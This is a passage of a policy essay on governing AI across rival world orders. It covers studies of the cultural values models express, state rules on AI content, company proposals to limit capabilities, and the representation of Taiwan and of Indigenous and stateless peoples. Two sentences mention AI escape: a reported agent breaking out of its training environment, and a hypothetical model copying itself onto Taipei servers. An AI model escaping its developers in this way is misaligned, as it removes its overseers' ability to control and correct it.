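Berlin and Gray are partly arguing about whose choices to protect. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. The Empire had two lawful faiths, but most people lived where only one was allowed.

A world order could easily preserve variety among countries while giving each person little choice. Suppose ten countries each enforce a different way of life. The world then contains ten ways of life, but each person can live only the one their country enforces. If all ten governments let people choose, the countries might become more alike, because each would contain a similar mixture, but every person would have more options.

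The options open to groups may matter as well as those open to individuals, because some ways of life need other people. Nobody can keep a language alive or observe a common day of rest alone, so a government that teaches a small language in its schools may be saving an option that would otherwise vanish. But it can do this without punishing anyone for speaking another language.

Requiring members to share certain values has the opposite effect to the Augsburg settlement. If a club admits only states with free speech and independent courts, its members can hold one another to those standards, which protects dissenters in member states. But the club also excludes whole societies, including any dissenters in them, who probably need the protection more.

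### Compatible civilisations

Zhao's principle of compatibility leaves more room for differences between civilisations than most liberal clubs would, because nobody has to profess democracy to belong. But people within a civilisation also disagree. On women's inheritance, for example, a conservative cleric in Cairo and a feminist lawyer in Tunis could both claim to speak from within Islam. The view that Zhao's world institution took to be Islamic would depend on which of them it consulted. Zhao's prepaid human rights might help the lawyer, but they would also give the institution a reason to overrule the cleric, since human rights are on his list of world-level problems. How much room either of them has therefore depends heavily on Zhao's expert committees, whose membership he has not settled.

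### Rawls and the decent peoples

John Rawls gave the most careful liberal answer in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He asked what principles liberal societies should follow towards societies that are not liberal, and he concluded that they should treat some of them as equals. He called these "decent" peoples. To qualify, a society must meet roughly these conditions:

1. It does not attack others or try to spread its beliefs by force.
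2. It protects basic human rights, including life, freedom from slavery, personal property, equal treatment of similar cases under the law, and some freedom of conscience.
3. Its legal system aims at a common good, and its judges and officials sincerely believe that it does.
4. It consults people through the groups they belong to. They may dissent, and officials must give them a serious reply.

Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan. Only Muslims can hold its highest offices, but it tolerates other religions and encourages their members to take part in public life. A liberal state could not exclude its own citizens from office because of their religion. Rawls still thought that liberal states should not use sanctions to change Kazanistan, or even pay it to become more liberal. He thought private groups could raise money for that purpose, but a government that did so would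 disrespect a society able to reform itself.

This is much more generous than a values gate. Rawls would not tolerate "outlaw states", which are aggressive or violate basic rights, and he allows liberal and decent peoples to intervene against them in grave cases. A middle group, which he called benevolent absolutisms, respects most human rights but gives its people no meaningful part in political decisions. These states may defend themselves but are not full members of his society of peoples. Rawls did not sort today's countries into these groups. China's place would depend mainly on whether its citizens can object to policy and get a serious reply, and its government and its critics would give very different answers to that question.

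Kok-Chor Tan, a political philosopher, objected that Rawls protects peoples at the expense of persons. A woman in Kazanistan who wants to hold high office but is barred because she has left Islam will get no help from liberal governments, although they would consider her exclusion unjust at home. Rawls could answer that she may dissent, and that outside pressure often discredits local reformers. The point about outside pressure is sometimes true, but it concerns which method works and doesn't show that her exclusion is acceptable.

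### When realists stop being indifferent

Realists ask much less of other societies. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, during the Cultural Revolution, because both governments feared the Soviet Union. In their joint communiqué, they acknowledged essential differences between their social systems but agreed to cooperate anyway. A realist order can include theocracies, democracies and one-party states. It offers little to people who disagree with their own government, because a great power will rarely risk a useful agreement for the sake of foreign dissidents.

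States stop being indifferent to each other's beliefs when those beliefs seem likely to be used against them. In *Revolution and War* (1996), the realist Stephen Walt argued that revolutions make war more likely, partly because revolutionaries hope, and their neighbours fear, that the revolution will spread. During the Cold War, the United States funded Radio Free Europe, which broadcast into the Soviet bloc, and communist governments jammed it.

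A popular AI model could be far more effective than a radio station because it answers each person's questions in their own language. A realist government would care a great deal what a rival's models tell its own citizens, though it might not care what they tell the rival's citizens.

### Whose values the models express

AI developers only partly control the views their language models express, because the models also pick up views from the text they learn from. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT models with national surveys and found that the answers of all five were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the newer models to answer like a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results for 71–81% of countries.

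Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) used a less direct test in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the UN's six official languages as each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive its description was. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Models were also more pro-China when prompted in Chinese. But American models differed significantly from one another over progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at the home market differed from those aimed at the world. So it would be misleading to talk of a single American or Chinese AI worldview.

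Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three AI models for personal advice on ten dilemmas, about matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, framed for users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers of people in the same country. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the surveys, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype. The advice on challenging a manager was also slightly more deferential than the surveys would suggest.

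The size of these gaps is uncertain. The two AI judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575, and the survey benchmark for arranged marriage was a question about divorce. Germany's gap was 0.68, not far below India's, so the gaps may partly arise because advice sounds more individualist than survey answers almost everywhere. Nigeria's much larger gap is harder to explain this way.

Scores of this kind vary with how the questions are asked. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between pairs of reasonable actions. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable across topics, roles and languages, but their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale depending on how the question was framed. They also cite a study in which models' answers to a values questionnaire had almost no correlation with their free-text responses to situations. Claims that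 one model is more secular than another are therefore safer than claims that a model has Sweden's values.

### Can a model adjust to its user?

If one model could adapt to everybody, it might not matter so much who built it. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models adapt, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of country and language. They measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the answers of people in that country. Before any adjustment, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much closer the models came when the researchers mentioned the user's country, and when they asked the model to predict how someone from that country would answer.

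| Model | User's country mentioned | Prediction requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.034 |

Mentioning the country changed many answers, but often not toward that country's views, and Qwen's answers moved slightly away from them on average. Prediction worked better for three of the models, though even the best results closed only about a fifth of the gap. Answers improved mostly on visible subjects such as religion and gender roles, and much less on democracy and trust in institutions.

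The models seem to contain more information about other societies than their own answers reflect. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested whether models' internal representations of two countries are more alike when people in those countries give similar survey answers. Across 43 countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance alone. It may therefore be possible to adjust the models' answers better to different societies.

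But a closer match to the national average is not always an improvement. In a country where 70% of people disapprove of divorce, a woman who asks an AI about leaving her husband may well belong to the other 30%. A model that gave her the majority's view because of her nationality would account for differences between countries but ignore disagreement within hers.

The national view a model learns may not even be the people's own. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. American models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less free media. That correlation could have other causes, so the researchers looked at China in detail. In a large open training dataset, 1.64% of the Chinese documents overlapped heavily with state-scripted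 or state-selected news, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers then trained a small open model further on scripted news. After 6,400 examples, its answers about the Chinese government were more favourable than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

Small models given recent extra training may exaggerate the effect, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the same pattern when the researchers repeated the international test on GPT-5.5. The researchers have no evidence that governments did this on purpose. A government that noticed the effect might start producing it deliberately, which would give realists another reason to treat models as part of national security.

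### Government rules on the values of AI

China regulates the values of AI directly. Article 4 of its 2023 measures on generative AI requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The official list of these values includes freedom, equality and democracy, but the Communist Party decides what they mean. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

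In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, was the only one of them released before the measures took effect. The difference between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which is evidence that the Chinese models weren't simply worse. Pan and Xu caution that this kind of study can't prove that the measures caused the refusals, but they describe a 2025 campaign in which regulators had companies improve their blocking of sensitive content.

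Where a model was made mattered more than the language of the question, so users abroad who ask in English can face the same limits. Someone in Nairobi who downloads a Chinese model may get answers that officials in Beijing shaped for a different public, though local developers can retrain an open model.

In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" covers only language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into them unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. The order is still in force. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and supplied standard contract language in a memo of 20 October 2026.

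The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has its own new contract clause for AI. Technology companies objected to several parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version, in effect since 19 October, aims to safeguard government data, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

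Both governments decide for themselves what counts as an acceptable view. The American executive order's example of an ideological dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion, comes from one side of American politics. Buyl and colleagues doubt that anyone can define neutrality well enough to regulate it. Building a model to give two sides equal space, for instance, means judging that both deserve it.

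But the American order leaves companies much more room than the Chinese rules do. An American company that dislikes the order can give up federal contracts, or sell the government one version and the public another. A Chinese company can't offer the public a version that ignores Article 4. The American order could still affect everyone if companies found it cheaper to train a single model for all their customers.

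Some people see the Chinese rules as one more example of cultural difference. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels describes asking the entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee whether censorship would distort Chinese models. Lee answered that different cultural zones will censor different things. The West, for example, has pressures over race and gender, and the Islamic world has rules against blasphemy.

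Lee has a point about taboos, which every society has, but value pluralism can't excuse everything he attributes to culture. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model called him a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That is false whatever a society's values are. Chinese citizens also disagree about what their models should be allowed to discuss, and many never had a say in the rules.

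### Fair principles for people who disagree

Zhao worries that an AI aligned with human values would imitate human vices. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Xia (2025) collects other objections to alignment. There is no single set of human values to align with, and the values people hold change over time. Trying to fix one set in machines could entrench the values that already dominate, often those of white, middle-class Western men.

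Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, started from this problem in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020). He argued that to align AI, we need principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, and that we don't need to discover the true morality first. He considered three ways to find such principles.

The first approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, the idea Xu borrowed from Rawls. Gabriel thought human rights were the best candidate, since people can support them on Islamic, Confucian, African or Western grounds. But agreement weakens as the questions become more specific. Almost every government says it opposes discrimination against women, but governments disagree about whether a particular marriage law discriminates.

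Another option is Rawls's veil of ignorance. We imagine people choosing principles for AI without knowing their own religion, sex, wealth or country. Any of them might belong to a minority, so they have a reason to protect minorities. In 2023, Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tried a simple version by having people choose how an AI assistant should help a group of players in a tree-cutting game. People who did not know whether they would have a good or a bad position were more likely to choose an assistant that helped the worst-off player. But the game involved an unequal harvest, and people who disagree about God may find it harder to imagine themselves without their beliefs.

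Gabriel's remaining option is social choice, combining people's actual views by voting or some other procedure. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. For a model used worldwide, somebody would first have to decide who votes. In a vote of all 8 billion people, a country of 50 million would have about 0.6% of the votes, so outsiders would almost entirely decide how the model answered its citizens. Separate national votes would avoid this, but would still let each country's majority outvote its minorities.

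### One question and three kinds of model

Suppose Amina's mother has died and left $90,000 to her two children. Their country's family law follows traditional Islamic inheritance rules, so Amina's brother gets $60,000 and she gets $30,000. Amina paid for her mother's care for six years. She asks an AI model whether she should accept the division.

Defenders of the rule argue that sons have a duty to support their relatives and so need more. Critics answer that in this family the daughter supported them. Many religious scholars would add that her brother is free to give her part of his share. So people disagree about values here, both within her tradition and across traditions.

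A single AI model for the whole world would give people everywhere the same kind of advice. If its developer favoured equal treatment, the model might encourage Amina to challenge the will of her community, which she could find either liberating or ignorant. The model might also get her country's law wrong. A developer with customers in a hundred countries might have the model decline to advise her to avoid giving offence, which would not help her either.

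A national model would probably know the law and could explain it in terms Amina recognises. But if her government wanted no debate about inheritance, the model might leave out reformers and dissenting scholars. Although the world would contain many models with different values, Amina would have access to only one.

With a model that users can adjust, she could ask for advice from within her faith, then for a secular view, and compare them. This seems best for Amina if the model adjusts well, but the results from Wedgwood and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does. Her brother might set up the family's account, so some information should be available under every setting, such as what the law is and where she can get help if he threatens her. Her community could also lose something, because it is harder to maintain a common practice when each member consults a different adviser. A pluralist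 should count that as a loss, though probably a smaller one than keeping Amina uninformed.

| Order | What it would probably permit | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao's Tianxia | Models for each civilisation, within limits that a world institution sets | People who disagree with whoever speaks for their civilisation |
| Rawls's society of peoples | National models, if citizens can object and get a serious reply | Women such as Amina, and countries that others judge not to be decent |
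| Liberal club with a values gate | Adjustable models among members | Everyone in the excluded countries, including dissenters |
| Realist balance | Whatever each state allows at home, and bans on foreign models that look threatening | Dissenters, and countries too poor to build a model |

Rawls would probably allow the inheritance law itself. His basic rights do not include full equality between men and women, but he did want decent societies to consult women properly. He suggested that where a group has suffered abuse, most of its representatives should come from among the victims. He would find it harder to accept a national model that hid the reformers' arguments, because people can't dissent effectively from a rule if they never hear the case against it.

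Governments would have the most freedom under a realist order, at least if they could build their own models. The Chinese government's emphasis on sovereignty has much the same result. Individuals would do better under liberal rules, but making shared values a condition of membership limits those rules to people whose governments already accept most of them. Tianxia is meant to leave room for both governments and individuals, but as it stands it protects civilisations better than it protects the people who disagree with them.

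Some of this conflict is avoidable. A treaty against training uncontrollable AI does not need to mention inheritance, so it could be open to every government. Countries that want stronger protection for free speech could agree on that separately. Amina's government could sign the treaty and still ban the adjustable model. A foreign charity might then offer her one to download. If a foreign government did the same to change her country's laws, it would, by Rawls's reasoning about subsidies, be failing to respect her society, even if Amina was glad to have the model.

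## What happens to people and bodies that are not states?

Neither the charity that offers Amina a model nor the company that trained it is a state, so neither has a vote in the UN General Assembly. But the company could update its model tonight and change the advice that millions of people get, while the charity can only pass on what others have built.

Non-state groups face very different problems. AI companies have power but no formal say in international decisions. Indigenous and stateless peoples have little power to press their claims about how others use AI. Taiwan has a government, an army and the world's most important chip factories, but no seat at the UN. A reform that helps one of these may do nothing for the others. For example, an AI organisation that gave seats to those who mattered most to the industry would admit Nvidia long before the Sámi of northern Europe.

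### Companies that propose their own limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that wanting people to stay in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

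A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct words in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the first correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next one 1/8. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, and a limit would bar companies from going below a set score until they had met the safety conditions.

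Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later by publishing his own company's results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool but doubts that it can support a limit by itself. The measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which it later learns to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

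Perplexity may still be a better measure than the main alternative, compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR's staff who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to counting compute, because much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A licence threshold set in arithmetic operations, like the one Trager and colleagues suggest, would miss that progress.

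Both companies have also restrained themselves without an agreement. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. He said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and, in future, wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

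Delays cost money in a race, so they are some evidence that the companies mean what they say. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. The companies deserve credit for stopping, though the public would probably still want an outside inspector to decide when they can restart. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

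Support for limits is also uneven across the industry. By late July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, together about three-quarters of the total, compared with 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

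Competition law may prevent even willing companies from agreeing to slow AI development. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders broke competition law by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", 2026).

Competition law exists because customers usually lose when rivals agree to offer less. If every bakery in a town agrees to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread goes up. If AI companies agree to hold back a more capable model, customers also get less, and a court may find it hard to tell whether the companies wanted safety, higher profits or both.

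Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce for "AI & Antitrust" (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

As Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea, companies could "individually" use the measure and each adopt common limits. Separate promises are probably easier to defend in court than a joint contract, but they are easier to abandon.

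A government could remove most of the difficulty by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for new legislation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes something similar, which is to give governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. So even the most powerful non-state actors may need a state to make their limits lawful and to make their rivals follow them.

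### Should companies have a seat?

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in "The AI Power Paradox" (2023) that governments should bring companies into the negotiations. The companies control the most capable systems and know the most about them, so rules that officials write alone are likely to fail. Bremmer and Suleyman would have companies attend international AI summits and sign the agreements, but would not give them the same rights as states, because states act on behalf of citizens.

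Critics answer that AI companies would then write their own regulations. A leading company might, for example, support an expensive licence because start-ups couldn't afford it. Suleyman was running an AI company when the article appeared, although this doesn't make its argument wrong.

Aviation shows that both sides have a point. The US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that Boeing had not fully explained a flight-control system to the regulator. Governments needed the company's knowledge, but they also needed someone independent enough to challenge it.

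One compromise already exists at the International Labour Organization. Since 1919, each member state has sent four delegates: two for its government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes separately. An AI organisation built this way could give companies a quarter of the votes and the people affected by AI another quarter. Choosing delegates for the people affected by AI would be harder than choosing workers' delegates was in 1919, because workers had unions and the people affected by AI include nearly everyone.

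Governments could get most of what they need from companies without giving them votes. They could require companies to give evidence and penalize them for leaving things out. Governments could then draw on the companies' knowledge while leaving the decision to people who do not profit from it directly.

Realists would expect companies to seek influence through their own governments. An American developer can lobby the White House about its talks with China, but a French start-up's government takes no part in those talks. The White House can also restrict American companies, for example by stopping Nvidia from selling its chips abroad.

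Zhao's theory probably implies the harshest treatment. The Zhou centre controlled shared resources such as rivers and minerals, and compute would be an obvious resource to control today. A world authority that did so would take it mainly from the five American companies that own most of it. That would reduce those companies' power over everyone else, but it would also put the world's AI under one institution that nobody could leave.

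### Taiwan

Taiwan has 23 million people and an elected government. It lost its place at the United Nations in 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative. Beijing holds that this settled Taiwan's status as part of China. The United States and some others reply that the resolution does not mention Taiwan.

In practice, Beijing has mostly succeeded in keeping Taiwan out of international bodies. According to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, China can keep Taiwan out of all UN activities, and Taiwan is similarly excluded from Interpol, the international police organisation. Interpol does not share its information with Taiwan, so Taiwanese police may not know that a foreign resident is wanted elsewhere. An international channel for AI incidents could leave Taiwan out in the same way. If a model escaped its developers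 and copied itself onto servers in Taipei, the engineers best placed to shut those servers down might be among the last to hear about it.

Taiwan's experience at the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, shows that observer status can be worth little. Its delegates attended as observers from 2009 to 2016, while its government was on better terms with Beijing, but then the invitations stopped. New Kerala's *China blocks Taiwan again from global health forums despite US, EU backing* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Taiwan was excluded for the tenth year in a row, despite American and European support.

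The World Trade Organization has treated Taiwan better because it admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade policy. Taiwan has been a full member on that basis since 2002, but its name is still disputed there. *Taiwan Pulls Out of WTO Event Over ‘Province of China’ Label* (Fang, 2026) reports that Taiwan withdrew from a ministerial conference in March because Cameroon, the host, had called it a "Province of China" on its delegates' visa documents.

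WAICO has no such definition. Any state can join, but according to SESEC, the Council may admit only non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Beijing does not consider Taiwan a state, and few other members are likely to insist that it is one. A commentary by CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, suggested that WAICO begin with uncontroversial work such as using AI in disaster response. Taiwan has a great deal of experience with earthquakes and typhoons, but its experts could probably contribute only as part of a Chinese delegation or through an informal working group.

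The rule on observers would also exclude TSMC, human rights organisations and Indigenous parliaments. But WAICO may accept money from companies, so a company could help pay for a meeting it had no formal right to observe.

#### A partner that does not sign

Taiwan is not among the signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, even though the United States leads Pax Silica and securing chips is one of its main purposes. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counts seven countries that signed the declaration in December 2025 and 25 signatories by August 2026.

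Taiwan has not signed the declaration but takes part in other ways. In January, Taiwan and the United States signed a separate joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles (Taipei Times, 2026). Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* treats this as part of a deepening partnership on chips. A Taiwanese deputy minister attended the June summit, where Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) describes Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant". When a reporter had asked earlier about full membership, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said he needed "a little bit of room" for sensitive talks, according to Focus Taiwan.

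The coalition was formed to protect the chip supply, yet Taiwan, its most important chipmaker, attends in effect as a permanent guest. Its partners seem to want its factories and advice without the dispute with Beijing that its signature might cause. Taiwan still gets much more from this arrangement than from the UN, because Washington has a reason to listen to it.

The reason may weaken with time as TSMC builds factories in Arizona, each of which makes the United States a little less dependent on the island. Taiwan could also become a bargaining chip. Xi raised it with Trump at the same November meeting where they discussed military AI, and a great power that wanted a concession on AI badly enough might offer one on Taiwan. Neither government has announced such a trade, but Taiwan would not be in the negotiations to object to one.

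#### Inside Tianxia

Under Zhao's principle of no outside, nobody could treat the Taiwanese as outsiders. Whether that would be an improvement may depend on how Taiwan was included, and there are at least two ways. It could be a sub-state with its own government and a direct relationship with the world institution, or a province of another sub-state, which would handle its affairs.

Tianxia's principle of no outside doesn't tell us what status Taiwan would have. In the Zhou system, a sub-state needed the centre's recognition to be legitimate, so the argument over recognition that now keeps Taiwan out of the UN would move to the world institution. Taiwan would also lose its position as an outsider, which today lets it run its own affairs and choose its partners. If the world institution ruled against it, it would have no outside to return to. Someone in Taipei could reasonably prefer to remain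 excluded if inclusion meant losing self-government.

#### Rules that avoid the question of statehood

An AI agreement would need Taiwan's cooperation whatever its status, because the best records of who is buying advanced chips are in its factories and packaging plants. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. Taiwan lost its IAEA membership after the 1971 vote, but the agency still inspects its nuclear sites and reports the results under the name "Taiwan, China". Beijing tolerates this, presumably because it doesn't want Taiwan to build a nuclear weapon.

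Trager and colleagues' certification scheme could work similarly, since it would certify "jurisdictions". An auditor can check whether the authorities in Taipei license data centres and control chip exports without deciding whether Taiwan is a country. But Taiwan would then obey rules it had no vote on, as it does with nuclear inspection. The WTO's definition is better in this respect because it comes with a vote. An AI organisation could copy it by admitting any territory that regulates its own chips and data centres, though China would probably have to accept this before joining, as it did at the WTO, where it became a member a few weeks before Taiwan.

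### Indigenous peoples and their data

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, set out in 2018 to build speech recognition for the Māori language. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech for it in ten days. The station turned down companies that wanted the recordings, because it thought Māori should decide what others did with them and share in any profit. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained partly on more than 1,000 hours of audio from the internet labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku Media asked who had given permission to use the audio.

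Privacy law offers little help here because it mostly protects individuals. Suppose a language has 1,000 speakers and 50 of them sell recordings of their voices to an AI company. All 50 have agreed, but the company can now sell a product that speaks the language of the other 950, perhaps badly, and tells their sacred stories to anyone who asks. Many Indigenous scholars and activists therefore want communities to have authority over data about them, which they call Indigenous data sovereignty.

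The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) supports them by recognising a right to control traditional knowledge and cultural heritage, but it is not a binding treaty. Another difficulty with the claim is that somebody has to decide for the community. Elders may want to keep the recordings private, while a teenager who has moved to the city may want a phone that understands her grandmother. A rule that let only the elders decide would treat her much as a national model treats Amina.

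Indigenous peoples have a long history of asking for a hearing and not getting one. In 1923 Deskaheh, a chief of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), travelled to Geneva to bring a complaint against Canada to the League of Nations. He stayed for more than a year, but the League never heard the case. Access has improved since then, though it varies greatly:

| Body | Non-states with a formal role | What they can do |
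|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | Employers' and workers' delegates | Vote |
| Arctic Council | Six Indigenous organisations | Speak and be consulted, but not vote |
| UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues | Eight experts chosen after consulting Indigenous organisations, beside eight whom governments nominate | Advise the UN |
| WAICO | None under the reported rule on observers | Depends on the Council |

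The Arctic Council's arrangement seems the most useful for AI. Its eight member states make the decisions, but they must consult the Indigenous organisations first, so governments have to hear objections even if they then ignore them. In most UN meetings, Indigenous representatives have to register as non-governmental organisations, a status that suits a campaign group better than a people with its own parliament.

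A disclosure rule might do more for Indigenous peoples than a seat in a governing body would. In 2024 governments adopted a treaty that requires patent applicants to name the Indigenous people whose knowledge an invention is based on, or to say that the source is unknown. A similar rule could require AI developers to disclose which Indigenous languages and archives they trained on. Communities would then know which developers to complain to, though they would not gain control over the models.

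### People without a state

The word "stateless" has two meanings. A stateless people has no state of its own, while a stateless person is not a citizen of any country. Most Kurds are stateless only in the first sense, because they are citizens of Turkey, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Most Rohingya, a Muslim minority from Myanmar, are stateless in both senses, because Myanmar's citizenship law excludes them.

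Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017, where the UN refugee agency helped to register them and take their fingerprints. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had passed their data to Myanmar, and that almost none of the refugees it interviewed knew they had agreed to this. The agency replied that it had asked for their consent. A refugee who needs a registration card to get food cannot easily refuse.

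Myanmar is a founding member of WAICO, according to SESEC's list. If the organisation discussed AI for identity checks at borders, only the government her family fled, or another government that took an interest, could speak for a Rohingya refugee. Any body made up only of states, including the UN General Assembly, has this problem.

Realist orders protect peoples without a state of their own only while someone finds them useful. The United States armed Kurdish forces in Syria against the Islamic State, then withdrew its troops from part of the border in 2019, shortly before Turkey attacked the Kurds there. A small people with a mineral deposit or data-centre site might get similar support for as long as the deposit or site was valuable.

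Zhao's theory omits communities between the state and the family, as Zarrow points out, though it ought to do better because it starts from the world and all its peoples. Indigenous peoples are usually communities of this kind. The Sámi, for example, live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and are a small minority in each. In a system whose members are states, those four governments would speak for them.

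A defender could reply that the Zhou system was more flexible than this suggests, because it was an alliance of tribes and a people did not need a modern state to belong. Zhao's version of the Golden Rule also requires us to ask what others want before we act on their behalf. If his world institution admitted self-governing communities as well as states, it could include the Sámi directly. But it would have to decide which communities qualified, and a centre can badly misjudge people it does not understand, as imperial China did with its frontier peoples.

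Stateless individuals might gain the most from Zhao's proposals. A Rohingya child would hold what Zhao calls prepaid human rights without citizenship, and the world institution could overrule Myanmar to protect them. The Chinese government's principle of non-interference would leave her to Myanmar's government. Liberal human rights treaties also promise rights to everybody, but they mostly rely on states to uphold them. Zhao's world institution could go further, if someone built it and if it did not use its power to declare her rights forfeit.

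### AI systems

A world order might one day have to decide whether AI systems can be members. Zeng Yi's hope for a society shared with superintelligent AI suggests that they could be. Zhao suggests that "super AI" might help with smart democracy, which would give AI a role in making decisions but not a claim to be represented. Altman and Brockman start from the opposite concern, that people must keep control over their own future.

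Giving AI systems votes would also reopen the argument over seats for companies. A developer can copy a model a million times and adjust every copy's goals, so unless the systems were independent of their makers, each one would add a vote for the company that trained it.

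## Could any of these orders bind everyone who matters?

A vote gives a group a say in an organisation's rules. But a rule against dangerous AI works only if everyone who could cause harm with such AI obeys it, including people who never had a vote.

### Who has to agree?

A single offender can cause some harms. If an AI model could help a small group make a pandemic virus, a rule that 99 laboratories out of 100 obeyed might prevent nothing. Partial obedience still helps when harms accumulate. If nine data centres in ten switched to clean power, most of the industry's emissions would disappear. If causing a harm requires leading-edge resources, a few companies and their governments could prevent it by themselves.

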